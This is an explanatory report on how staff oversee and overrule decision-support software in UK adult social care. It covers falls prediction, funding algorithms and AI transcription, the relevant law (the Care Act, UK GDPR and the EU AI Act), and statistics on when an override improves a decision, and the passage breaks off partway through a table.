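# Human oversight of decision-support software in adult social care

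## What the software does and how staff can overrule it

Adult social care is practical, social and emotional support for adults who need help with daily life because of disability, illness or old age. It covers washing, dressing, meals, company and help to get out of the house. Software is now involved in many decisions about this support, such as which person to visit first, how many hours of care to fund and what to write in the record. A decision-support system is any software whose output informs or determines a decision about a person's care. Human oversight means staff check the output, replace it when it is wrong, and stop using the system if it does harm.

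### Who receives care and who decides

Paid workers provide care in care homes, day centres and people's own homes, and relatives and friends provide it unpaid, according to the University of Oxford's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, reports that England's paid workforce numbers more than 1.5 million and that the UK has almost six million unpaid carers.

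In England, getting publicly funded care starts with a request to one of the 153 councils with social care duties. *Social care 360*, published by the King's Fund, a health think tank, counts 2.0 million new requests from 1.4 million people in 2024/25. An assessor, often a social worker or an occupational therapist, examines what the person can and cannot do. The council then checks that the person's needs reach a national eligibility threshold and that their savings and other assets do not exceed £23,250, a limit unchanged since 2010/11. (LocalGov's *social care* news page reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised in September 2026 to build a National Care Service free at the point of need, which would presumably remove the asset limit.) Someone who meets both conditions gets a care plan, and the council either arranges the care or gives them a direct payment to buy it.

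On 31 December 2025, 683,000 people were receiving long-term support through a council, 486,000 of them in the community and most of the rest in residential or nursing homes (Department of Health and Social Care, *Adult social care client level data, England*, 2026). ADASS (2026), the association of councils' directors of adult social services, estimated from 136 replies to its spring survey that over 400,000 people were waiting for an assessment, for care or a direct payment to begin, or for a review of their plan. A queue of that size makes time-saving software attractive, but it also leaves staff little time to check what the software produces.

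Other countries make the decision differently. Germany has compulsory long-term care insurance, and assessors score how far an applicant can manage alone. The score determines which of five care grades the person receives, each with its own benefits. Australia's scheme for older people's care at home has funding levels that apply nationwide.

### Three families of software

A predictive tool estimates a future event or need, such as a fall, a hospital admission or the hours of care someone will require. To predict falls, developers fit a model to the past records of many people, some of whom fell and some of whom did not. The model gives weight to factors associated with falling, such as age, earlier falls and certain medicines. When staff run the model on a new person's record, it returns a score, and a flag appears if the score passes a chosen threshold. Sensors in the home can also supply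 data. In *Clear the fog*, a post for the Nuffield Trust, Lobont (2026) mentions sleep patterns, falls and toilet visits among the things AI can monitor to flag a risk. More trips to the toilet at night, for instance, can be an early sign of infection.

Some sensor equipment, such as a mat that rings when a person leaves the bed, follows a fixed rule and predicts nothing. According to a University of Warwick briefing, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care services in England, uses AI for predictive risk modelling in adult social care. As a regulator, the Commission is a step removed from any one person's care. The Local Government Association (LGA), the membership body for councils, reports that councils are exploring prediction to prevent falls.

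Funding classification software converts assessment answers into a funding level, a weekly sum or a number of hours. Australia's home-care scheme uses an algorithm for this, which official inquiries have since examined. Such software usually follows written rules that give each answer points and use a table to convert the total into a level, but it could also be a trained model. The University of Warwick briefing reports that councils are increasingly piloting AI in resource allocation and triage. A model trained on past awards would repeat their pattern, including any awards that were too low.

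A summarising tool turns a recorded conversation or case notes into a transcript, a summary or a draft assessment. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a public record from December 2025, describes one in detail. Staff record a conversation on a council device. One trained model turns the speech into text, and a large language model (a system that generates text by predicting likely words) summarises it. The worker edits the draft and copies it into the council's case management system. The project covers up to 6,000 hours of conversation over twelve months. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* describes a trial of the same product, which also produces a list of actions and uses built-in prompts to pick out the relevant parts of a conversation. These prompts are written instructions to a trained model, agreed between Camden and the supplier, and a badly chosen one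 could leave the same kind of need out of every summary.

Written rules help oversight because anyone with access to them can work out by hand why a person got a given result. But the result can be wrong when the form leaves out relevant circumstances. If it has no question about a husband who does all the lifting and is about to have an operation, the total will be too low for everyone in that position. With a trained model, nobody wrote the rule down, so a worker may see that a score is high but not be able to see why. The model may also do badly on people who were rare in the records used to train it. Staff who check a rules-based result should therefore look for circumstances that the form left out. With a trained model, they also have to ask whether the output is plausible for this person at all.

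### One case, from home visit to care plan

In an invented case, Mrs Hall, who is 84, has come home from hospital after a fall. Her council uses all three types of software.

A predictive tool uses a woman's records to calculate a score, which places her near the front of the queue for a visit. Staff can first intervene by correcting the inputs. If her fall is recorded twice, once by the ambulance service and once by the hospital, a duty worker who notices can delete the duplicate and recalculate the score. The worker can also disregard the score and use their own judgement to book the visit.

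At the visit, the social worker asks Mrs Hall for permission to record, and she can refuse. When someone refuses in Newcastle, staff stop and delete the recording and go back to pen and paper, which is the fallback (the way of working used when a system is off). Refusing does not change the person's access to care.

If Mrs Hall agrees, the social worker receives a draft summary after the visit. Suppose the draft records that she manages the stairs, but she said she manages them on good days. The social worker has to catch the error at this stage because the funding decision will rest on the summary. Newcastle requires the practitioner to review the transcript and make any amendments before anything enters the case file. Requiring a person to review an output before it takes effect is called putting a human in the loop.

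Nearly everyone supports keeping a human in the loop, but opinions differ on what it achieves. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, drew on 101 council case studies and interviews with 35 people and concluded that AI notes and transcripts are typically good enough and easy for officers to review. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, heard more doubt from councils, suppliers and sector bodies. Contributors asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy team, and worried that when tools go beyond transcription into inference, readers can no longer tell what the person said from what the software added. Lacey's briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence draws on six discussions and one session with 54 people in August 2026, and is not presented as formal research. The worry is still fair. A social worker can check a transcript against her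 memory or a recording, but an inferred phrase such as "low motivation" has nothing in the recording to match, so she has to decide whether she would have written it herself.

Next, the classification software converts the assessment into ten hours of care a week. The social worker thinks Mrs Hall needs fourteen, because she is unsteady at night and her daughter works shifts. If the social worker has the power to enter fourteen instead, she can override the software, which means replacing its output with her own decision in one case. If not, she can escalate, which means referring the disputed output to someone who can change it, perhaps a team manager or a funding panel. Escalation needs a named person with both the authority and the time to answer, or the ten hours will stand.

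Mrs Hall and her daughter can contest the plan too. In England they would complain to the council and then to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. LocalGov reported in September 2026 that complaints about adult social care rose 22% last year. Such an appeal only works if the family knows that software contributed to the result. Newcastle tells people at the start of a meeting that it is being recorded, but its entry under appeals and review covers only the right to refuse the tool and gives no procedure for disputing a summary already on file.

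Each of these steps corrects only one case. If team managers find that the software gives too few hours to everyone who needs help at night, case-by-case overrides won't help people whose workers miss the fault. The organisation can then choose withdrawal, which means switching all cases to the fallback, temporarily or permanently, or a model change, which means replacing, retraining or re-tuning the model or the rules while the system stays in use. Newcastle has monthly and quarterly oversight and a formal evaluation at the end of its project, but its public record does not include an error rate at which the council would stop using the system. Outside firms manage the models, so Newcastle cannot retrain them itself.

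### Errors, habits and drift

A predictive tool can raise a false alarm, by flagging someone who would have been safe, or make a miss, by failing to flag someone who comes to harm. For example, among 1,000 people living at home, 50 of whom will fall in the next month, a tool might flag 40 of those 50 and also 95 of the 950 who will not fall. It is much better than chance, but it misses 10 people, and about seven in ten of its flags (95 of 135) are false alarms. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch some of those 10 but produce more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. Where to set the threshold depends on how serious a wasted visit is compared with a broken hip, which is a judgement for people to make.

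Summaries contain errors, from misheard words to statements that nobody made. The supplier of Magic Notes reports 98% transcription accuracy, according to Newcastle City Council. If this means that 98% of words are correct, the transcript of a 6,000-word conversation would still contain 120 wrong words. Accuracy may also be lower than this average for people with strong accents or atypical speech, a risk the council lists. The figure does not cover the summary, where the most common danger may be omissions, which are harder to spot than incorrect statements.

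Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting wrong outputs that the person could have caught. Fluent prose makes it more likely, and Lacey's contributors were concerned about complacency when text is fluent but incomplete. Time pressure probably makes it worse. Parker, who writes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, warned in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that the consequences could be serious if social workers do not review transcription outputs properly.

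Deskilling happens more slowly, as staff lose the ability to do a task without the software or never develop it. The contributors to Lacey's briefing worried most about students and newly qualified workers who use AI before they have learnt to record and analyse a case themselves. In remarks reported by the charity CARE, Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers explained that the time workers spend writing helps them make sense of what they have heard. A team that has forgotten how to write an assessment will also struggle when the system goes off.

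Drift is a fall in a model's accuracy because people, services or records have changed since developers built it, even though the software has not. Care records in England show how quickly such changes can happen. Only 41% of registered care providers had digital care records in December 2021, according to DHSC's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026). By March 2026, the estimate was 83.7% of provider locations, according to DHSC's *Adult social care provider statistics, England* (2026). If developers had trained a model on digital records from 2021, nearly all their data would have come from early adopters.

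### How many organisations use it

The widest survey of councils, the LGA's *State of the sector* (2025), ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Of the councils that replied, 95% were using or exploring AI, and 44% of that group had used it in adult health and social care. Generative AI, the kind behind summarising tools, was far more common than predictive AI, at 83% against 20%. Only a third of councils replied, and the LGA warns against treating them as typical. The 95% also includes councils that were only exploring AI, and half of the respondents said they were at the beginning of their work with it.

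The figure for transcription is firmer and more recent. The Ada Lovelace Institute found AI transcription tools in use for social care at 85 local authorities, CARE reported in February 2026. Fenning's review, published that April, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses of AI in councils. Councils seem to use prediction less and to be less confident with it. *Mission and Method* (Holmes, 2026) presents a 2025 survey with 139 replies, in which 20% of directors of adult social services described their council as aware of and confident with predictive analytics, compared with 65% for remote monitoring and smart home technology.

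Of the 1,085 care providers that answered DHSC's technology survey in February and March 2025, 43% used monitoring equipment with sensors and 27% used no care technology at all. Among those supporting ten people or fewer, 40% used none. The sensor category includes both falls prevention and acoustic monitoring, so it doesn't show how many providers use predictive tools. In March 2026, Lobont judged that understanding of how, or whether, providers use AI was poor.

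Beam, the company that sells Magic Notes, advertises on an undated page for adult social care that over 130 UK local authorities trust it, compared with the Ada Lovelace Institute's figure of 85. *Member updates*, from Social Enterprise UK, of which Beam is a member, gives 65,000 practitioners at over 200 organisations, but that total includes central government, health and employment services. Neither Beam's figure nor Social Enterprise UK's shows how many councils use the product in adult social care, or whether a short trial counts. Beam's figure may be higher than the Ada Lovelace Institute's because it is more recent, or because it includes trials or other council departments.

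## What law and guidance require of human oversight

Mrs Hall's social worker wants to give her fourteen hours of care a week, but the software has calculated ten. In practice her council decides, within legal limits, who can change that figure. The UK has no statute on AI, so those limits come from general rules on social care, public bodies and personal data. The European Union has a dedicated AI law with explicit powers to overrule and stop a system, but those provisions do not apply until December 2027.

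### The duty to decide about the individual

In England, the Care Act 2014 makes the council responsible for care decisions, whatever software it uses. Under section 9, the council must assess any adult who appears to need care and support. The assessment must cover how the person's needs affect their wellbeing and what they want to achieve in daily life, and the council must involve the person and any carer. Regulations under the Act require the assessor to be trained and competent. The council must also give written reasons for its decision on eligibility, and a software score alone would hardly give the person a reason they could check or answer.

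Statutory guidance under the Act, which councils must follow unless they have good reason not to, covers software that sets personal budgets (the sums that councils allot to meet people's needs). The government warns in it that complex algorithmic systems may not work for everyone, and gives deafblind people as an example. The Supreme Court considered a points-based scheme for setting such budgets, under earlier legislation, in *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012). It let the council start from the scheme's figure, provided that staff then costed the services the claimant needed in enough detail to see whether the figure was too high or too low.

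Public law adds a rule against fettering discretion. When Parliament gives a public body a choice, the body may adopt a policy, but it must stay willing to depart from it when someone presents a good reason. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a company had sought grants for gas cylinders. The House of Lords accepted the Board's practice of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25 because the Board had been willing to hear the company's argument for an exception.

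A council may therefore normally use a table that gives people like Mrs Hall ten hours. If it locks the field so that nobody can enter another figure, it has probably fettered its discretion. But the rule against fettering does not entitle the social worker herself to enter fourteen. The council can comply by having a manager or panel who will listen and can change the result, so public law protects escalation more firmly than it protects override by frontline staff.

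A council also remains bound by the public sector equality duty when it buys a product. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, cites a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on police facial recognition. The manufacturer had refused, citing commercial confidentiality, to release details that would have allowed a test for bias. The court held that this left the police unable to discharge their duty. A council would have the same problem if its supplier refused to reveal how often a falls model misses people in each ethnic group.

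### When a decision counts as automated

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has rules for decisions that software makes alone. Its old Article 22 banned such decisions if they had legal or similarly serious effects, except under a few conditions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant effect. Decisions about care funding would almost certainly count as significant, since Shoosmiths treats the allocation of public resources such as benefits and housing as a legal effect.

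The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, presents the reform as a shift from prohibition to safeguards in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Adult social care gets much less of this new freedom than other services. Article 22B keeps a restriction on significant decisions that rest even partly on special category data, which includes information about health, and a care assessment is full of it. Software may decide alone only on one of these grounds:

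- The person has given explicit consent to the use of all the data behind the decision.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and there is a substantial public interest.
- The law requires or authorises the decision, and there is a substantial public interest.

Consent is a weak basis when the person depends on the council for help. A council relying on legal authority would need a law that authorises the decision, and the Care Act fits poorly because it requires the council to involve the person. Shoosmiths suggests that organisations using such data consider whether the safest course is to build in meaningful human involvement before the decision. A private care company also cannot base a solely automated significant decision on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground for using data that covers purposes such as safeguarding.

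The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making, sets out how much human involvement the regulator currently considers enough. The reviewer should assess the decision when this can still affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the result. The ICO expects this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

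Some common arrangements would fail this test. If the social worker only types in the assessment answers and cannot change the ten hours, her work does not count as involvement in the decision, because the ICO treats a system that decides on human-entered data as automated. A panel that sees only disputed cases adds no human involvement to the other cases. Expert design of the points table does not help either, because the ICO does not count design work as involvement in a particular decision.

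In the ICO's view, rules-based software makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. But a points table that turns Mrs Hall's mobility and memory into hours of care evaluates her personally, which makes it more like the ICO's example of automated benefit entitlement.

The nearest comparison for predictive tools is a hospital system that sorts patients by urgency. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), such a system falls within the rules on automated decision-making if nobody meaningfully reviews its ranking. The rules would probably also apply to a council that let a falls score alone set the order of home visits, if a delay could do serious harm. The ICO says that summarising a meeting is usually outside the rules because the summary seldom has a significant effect by itself. The ordinary duty to keep personal data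 accurate still applies to the summary.

This reading comes from draft guidance, which the ICO published on 31 March 2026 and now plans to finalise in winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. Since May the regulator has also had a duty to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and courts will have to take that code into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* does not expect the code to take effect before 2027. Ministers can also specify under Article 22D, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so they could relax the test without a new Act.

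### What the person can demand

If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires an explanation specific to the case, including the factors that contributed to the outcome. A general privacy notice is not enough. The human reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and must consider any new evidence from the person.

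The organisation has one month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex. Even one month is a long wait for someone who is unsteady at night. The ICO recognises that people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision, so some of the people who need this right will find it hardest to use, because they have to ask for it.

In the draft, the ICO tells organisations to monitor the outcomes of these reviews, because frequent reversals in individual cases may be a sign that the system itself needs attention. It does not set a rate of reversal at which they must withdraw the software.

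These safeguards do not apply when a person takes a meaningful part in the original decision. Mrs Hall then has no right under Article 22C to an explanation of the outcome or a review of it, although she can still use the council's complaints procedure. This gives organisations a reason to describe their software as decision support, and the ICO's impact assessment notes that many do. If the reviewer looked competent on paper but approved everything, Mrs Hall would be worse off than with an openly automated decision and a working appeal. To claim the safeguards, she would have to show that the review was a formality. Her best evidence could be the record that the ICO expects organisations to keep of each reviewer's part in the decision.

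She can also object under Article 21 when a council relies on its public task to use her data. Shoosmiths thinks this right will bring human review to many decisions outside Article 22C. The council must stop using the data in that way unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. It would probably have such grounds for keeping an assessment on file, but it might find them harder to show for an experimental falls score when staff can rank the visits themselves.

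### Guidance in England, Scotland and Wales

England still appears to have no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care*, a Procedures Online template that councils adapt for their own staff, stated that there was none as of January 2026. No later document discussed here provides any. The coming ICO code concerns personal data in every sector, and the Care Act guidance on personal budgets covers only one use of algorithms. Social workers must instead apply their general professional standards, which require them to be accountable for their practice and to record how they reach decisions.

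The government's *AI Playbook*, a voluntary guide for civil servants, advises caution about fully automated decisions that involve someone's health or safety. Central government must publish records of its algorithmic tools. Shoosmiths notes that local government does not yet have to, so families may not find a public record of the software their council uses.

Scotland has gone further, in a letter dated 17 August 2026 to the heads of health boards, councils and the partnerships that run care locally. McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) wrote *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for the Scottish Government, the councils' association COSLA and the Digital Office for Scottish Local Government. They encourage every organisation to have a multidisciplinary AI oversight group. They want AI to support professional judgement, with human oversight of decisions that affect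 people. They also ask organisations to plan for a system's whole life, up to its re-evaluation or retirement, and to involve trade union representatives early.

The letter does not specify who may overrule an output or what should trigger withdrawal. It says a full framework, still in preparation, will give more detail on each stage. It also refers to a draft policy for Scottish councils under which data ethics boards, with outside and citizen members where possible, would review, approve and monitor AI projects. A board that can approve a tool could also refuse to renew it, though the letter leaves that to each council.

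Wales has its own duty to assess people's needs, under the Social Services and Well-being (Wales) Act 2014. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR set the same minimum requirements for automated decisions in England, Wales and Scotland.

### The EU's power to override and duty to suspend

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit oversight rules of any law discussed here. They apply to high-risk systems and divide duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. In care, the deployer would usually be a municipality, an insurer or a care company.

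Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The staff who oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

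Halting funding software safely means switching to a fallback, such as paper forms, with someone available to run it. The Act leaves much of this to the provider's instructions and the deployer's own organisation.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think its use puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, even if a human takes the final decision. The UK safeguards, by contrast, do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved.

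Only some care software is high-risk under the Act. The Act's list includes AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A trained model that a municipality used to recommend care hours would therefore be on the list. Using a falls predictor only to plan a home care company's rounds would not by itself put it there. Software that counts as a medical device can also be high-risk under separate provisions.

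A tool for transcribing conversations will usually not be on the list. Even within a listed area, the Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a summarising tool that also rated someone's level of risk could lose it.

Rules-based software may fall outside the EU AI Act, whose recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. A program that only adds up the points for a German care grade is probably not AI under the Act, however serious a mistake would be for the applicant. EU data protection law can still apply to it.

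The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as eligibility decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already on the market when the duties begin. Older guides still give the original date, including Shoosmiths' report, which states the law as at 1 January 2026. Shoosmiths does not expect the Act to affect UK councils directly, but suppliers that sell in both the EU and the UK may build the same override and stop functions into the products they sell to councils.

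### Green's objection and the case for institutional checks

These rules rely heavily on a person noticing when an output is wrong. Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that most people cannot do this reliably. He surveyed 41 policies, some of which prohibited solely automated decisions, while others stressed staff discretion or required human input to be meaningful. He compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people often defer to wrong advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly.

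Green also claims that such policies can do harm. A promise that someone will catch the errors makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool. When an error gets through, the member of staff who approved it is blamed, rather than the managers who chose the tool or the suppliers who built it. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, had earlier called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

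Professional guidance supports his point about blame. Under the Scottish regulator's principles, as McLaughlin and colleagues summarise them, those who use AI remain accountable for the quality and accuracy of their work, even where AI contributed to it. A social worker could therefore have to answer to her regulator for a faulty summary, even though her council chose the tool and set her caseload. Data protection law, by contrast, places the main duties and any ICO fine on the organisation. Shoosmiths infers that organisations must actively train human reviewers and assess the quality of their work. If the ICO enforced that, an employer could not easily defend itself by blaming the person who clicked "approve".

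The claim about ability is harder to judge from law alone, and much of the evidence comes from outside social care. People can miss many errors and still catch some that matter. A social worker who has just spent an hour with Mrs Hall knows things that are not in any model's data. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve that case before the agency could adopt the tool.

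Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, shares the doubts about human overseers and proposes designing oversight to allow for their failings. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he distinguishes oversight that forms part of making a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. He borrows from democratic government, which limits officials' terms, spreads decisions among several people, requires reasons and allows appeals in case officials prove unreliable. He argues that the AI Act requires competent overseers but offers little guidance on making their oversight effective.

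In a council, Laux's approach might mean that permission to use a tool expires after a year unless managers make the case again, or that a second worker independently assesses a sample of cases. An expiry date would require few resources, but second assessments would take staff away from people still waiting for a first one, which is a real objection to doing many of them. Green's approach puts most of the scrutiny before adoption, when a council has the least local evidence about how staff will use the tool, so that approach also needs something like Laux's continuing checks.

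Publishing information takes fewer resources than other checks, but it is a limited check. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's register of algorithms through its entry for Avola, a rules-based tool that helps caseworkers decide on welfare benefits. They worked with eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices to identify hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including deteriorating performance and people's inability to contest wrongful decisions. The study was small and covered welfare, not social care. Still, Dutch municipal ombudsmen have a mandate to investigate and the city must cooperate, so they can pursue a fault that a caseworker could only report.

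### Who may override, who may stop and who must be told

| Rules | Who may override in one case | Who may stop the system | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care Act and public law, England | Someone at the council with real authority to depart from the usual result, not necessarily the social worker | The council, with no fixed error rate that obliges it to | The person, who gets a record of the assessment and written reasons on eligibility |
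| UK GDPR, solely automated decision | A trained reviewer with authority, when the person asks | The organisation, or the ICO by enforcement order | The person, with an explanation of the decision and how to challenge it |
| UK GDPR, decision with meaningful human involvement | The reviewer, before the decision takes effect | The organisation, or the ICO by enforcement order; a successful objection stops the use of one person's data | The person, about the use of their data and the right to object |
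| Scotland's interim guidance | No named role, though professional judgement comes first | No named role, though planning should cover retirement of the system | Union representatives, early on; openness with the public encouraged |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses, from 2 December 2027 | Staff whom the deployer assigns to oversight | Those staff can interrupt it; the deployer must suspend use if it presents a risk | The person affected; workers and their representatives if the system is used at work; the provider or distributor and the market authority if there is a risk |

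## When an override improves a decision

A council that lets staff overrule its software also has to tell them when to do so. Psychologists have studied this question since at least the 1940s by comparing two ways of making a forecast. The American psychologists Grove and Meehl describe one as a formal method that uses an equation or a table, and the other as an informal conclusion reached "in the head". An override replaces the formal result with the informal conclusion.

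### The broken leg

Paul Meehl gave the standard argument for overrides in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate, because the broken leg will keep him at home and the formula doesn't take it into account.

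Social care has its own "broken-leg" cases, in which a worker knows a fact that is decisive, easy to verify and missing from the tool's data. For example, a falls tool might flag a man who lived alone until he moved into a nursing home yesterday, so a home visitor would find his flat empty. A worker's feeling that a client has seemed brighter lately meets none of these three conditions.

Meehl did not mean the example to justify frequent exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, reviewed comparisons of experts with statistical formulas in areas such as bankruptcy, parole and psychiatric diagnosis. They counted close to 140 studies and knew of very few in which the experts did better. They also reported that, in the few settings researchers had tested, experts who saw a formula's result and could try to improve on it did worse than the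 formula alone, which suggests that they made too many exceptions.

In one of those tests, researchers told participants that a simple rule picked the winner of an annual baseball award 70% of the time. The baseball experts scored lower than the novices, apparently because they followed the rule less often, and both groups would have done better by following it every time. Predicting a baseball award is very different from making decisions about home care, and Dawes and colleagues regretted that so few settings had been tested.

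Researchers split expert judgements into a part that a weighted sum of the known facts could reproduce and a remainder that presumably reflected intuition. Only the weighted-sum part matched real outcomes. If the same is true of social workers, a general impression of facts already included in the software's score is a poor reason to override it.

Whether an override improves a decision therefore depends largely on what staff know that the formula leaves out. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout claim that formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts do, but only when both use the same evidence. Mrs Hall's social worker also has evidence from her visit. Dawes and colleagues describe a medical study in which such knowledge seems to have helped. A doctor who had examined intensive care patients and taken their histories predicted their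 outcomes better than a scoring system did, although a later version of the system outperformed that kind of judgement.

However, meeting the person does not guarantee a better prediction. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers spoke to prisoners and had their records, yet their ratings hardly predicted who would fail on parole. No correlation exceeded 0.06, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts about the prisoner's record reached 0.22, which is still weak. An interview improves a prediction when it uncovers something that affects the outcome, which an impression of someone's character may not do.

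*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent test with over 41,000 human judgements. Its ten datasets cover tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting rearrest, but nothing from social care. In 21% of cases the AI's answer was right and differed from the person's own, and people switched to it only 34% of the time. In another 13% the AI's differing answer was wrong, and people kept their own 80% of the time. People therefore rightly rejected the AI's answer in about 10% of all cases and wrongly rejected it in about 14%. They still did better with advice than without it, but on these averages they would have done even better by always accepting it.

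### How much evidence an override needs

Errors in social care are seldom equally bad, but counting right and wrong answers treats them as if they were. The rule for when to override the software therefore has to account for how bad each kind of mistake is.

If a client's chance of falling is p and a missed fall is k times as bad as a needless visit, the expected loss, measured in needless visits, is p × k without a visit and 1 − p with one. A visit is therefore worthwhile when p × k is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + k). For example, if a missed fall is as bad as four needless visits, k is 4 and a visit is worthwhile for anyone whose chance of falling exceeds 20%.

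The value of k should include only the harm that a visit could prevent. A broken hip is hundreds of times worse than a wasted hour, but k is much smaller than that if a visit prevents only one fall in twenty.

Suppose a service has 1,000 clients, 100 of whom will fall in the next few months. Its tool has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80 of the people who will fall and misses 20. Its specificity is 85%, so it leaves 765 of the 900 who won't fall unflagged and wrongly flags the other 135. Of the 215 people flagged, 80 will fall, a chance of 37%. Of the 785 not flagged, 20 will fall, a chance of about 2.5%. With a threshold of 20%, staff who know nothing else about the clients should visit everyone with a flag and nobody else.

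A new fact justifies dismissing a flag only if it lowers the client's chance of falling to the 20% threshold. In terms of odds, it must cut them from 0.59 (80 to 135 among flagged people) to 0.25 (1 to 4). The fact must therefore be about 2.4 times as likely in a flagged person who will not fall as in one who will. Suppose a worker sees a client walking steadily, and that 60% of flagged people who will not fall walk steadily, compared with 40% of those who will. Steady walking is then only 1.5 times as likely in the group who will not fall. It lowers the client's chance of falling from 37% to 28%, which is still above the threshold, so the visit should go ahead.

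Adding a flag takes stronger evidence. The odds that an unflagged person will fall are 20 to 765, or 0.026, so to reach the threshold the evidence must be nearly 10 times as likely in someone who will fall as in someone who will not. A new medicine that causes dizziness might be three times as likely among people who will fall, which raises the chance of a fall to about 7%. If the worker also saw the client stumble, and a stumble is four times as likely in that group, the two facts together are 12 times as likely and pass the threshold. But she can multiply the figures only if the facts are independent. If the medicine caused the stumble, she is partly counting the same evidence twice. If the tool already uses the list of medicines, she should not count the medicine at all.

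A manager can use the same threshold to judge overrides in bulk. Dismissing flags helps only if more than four in five of the dismissed flags were false alarms. A worker who dismissed flags at random would be right 63% of the time and would still do harm. Adding visits helps if more than one in five of the added people would have fallen, so a worker could be wrong three times out of four and still improve matters. A manager who only counts how often overrides turn out right would praise the dismissals and criticise the additions. Field studies have measured how good real overrides are, and their results depend on whether they count correct overrides or apply the threshold.

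The example also shows that workers should not settle disagreements about k case by case. If k were below about 1.7, even flagged clients would not be worth a visit, and if it were above 38, every client would be. A worker who adds visits because she thinks falls matter more than her managers think they do is changing k for her own clients alone. She may be right, but she should argue for changing k for everyone.

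### Spotting errors and being ready to act

Two workers can use the same threshold and still differ in how well they spot a bad flag. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to separate this ability from the willingness to intervene. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and their response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they see. The reviewer's sensitivity is a different measure from the tool's 80% sensitivity.

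A researcher can calculate sensitivity and the threshold for acting from the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects (H) and the share of right outputs that they also reject (F). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses the version in which sensitivity is Z(H) − Z(F) and the threshold is −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)], where Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer with a higher threshold wants more evidence before acting.

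Suppose reviewers in the invented service go through the 215 flags. The reviewers in the table who dismiss any flags all have a sensitivity of about 1.1 and differ only in how readily they dismiss a flag. The last column subtracts four for every correct flag they dismiss.

| Reviewer | False alarms dismissed, of 135 | Correct flags dismissed, of 80 | Net benefit, in needless visits |
|---|---|---|---|
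| Accepts every flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
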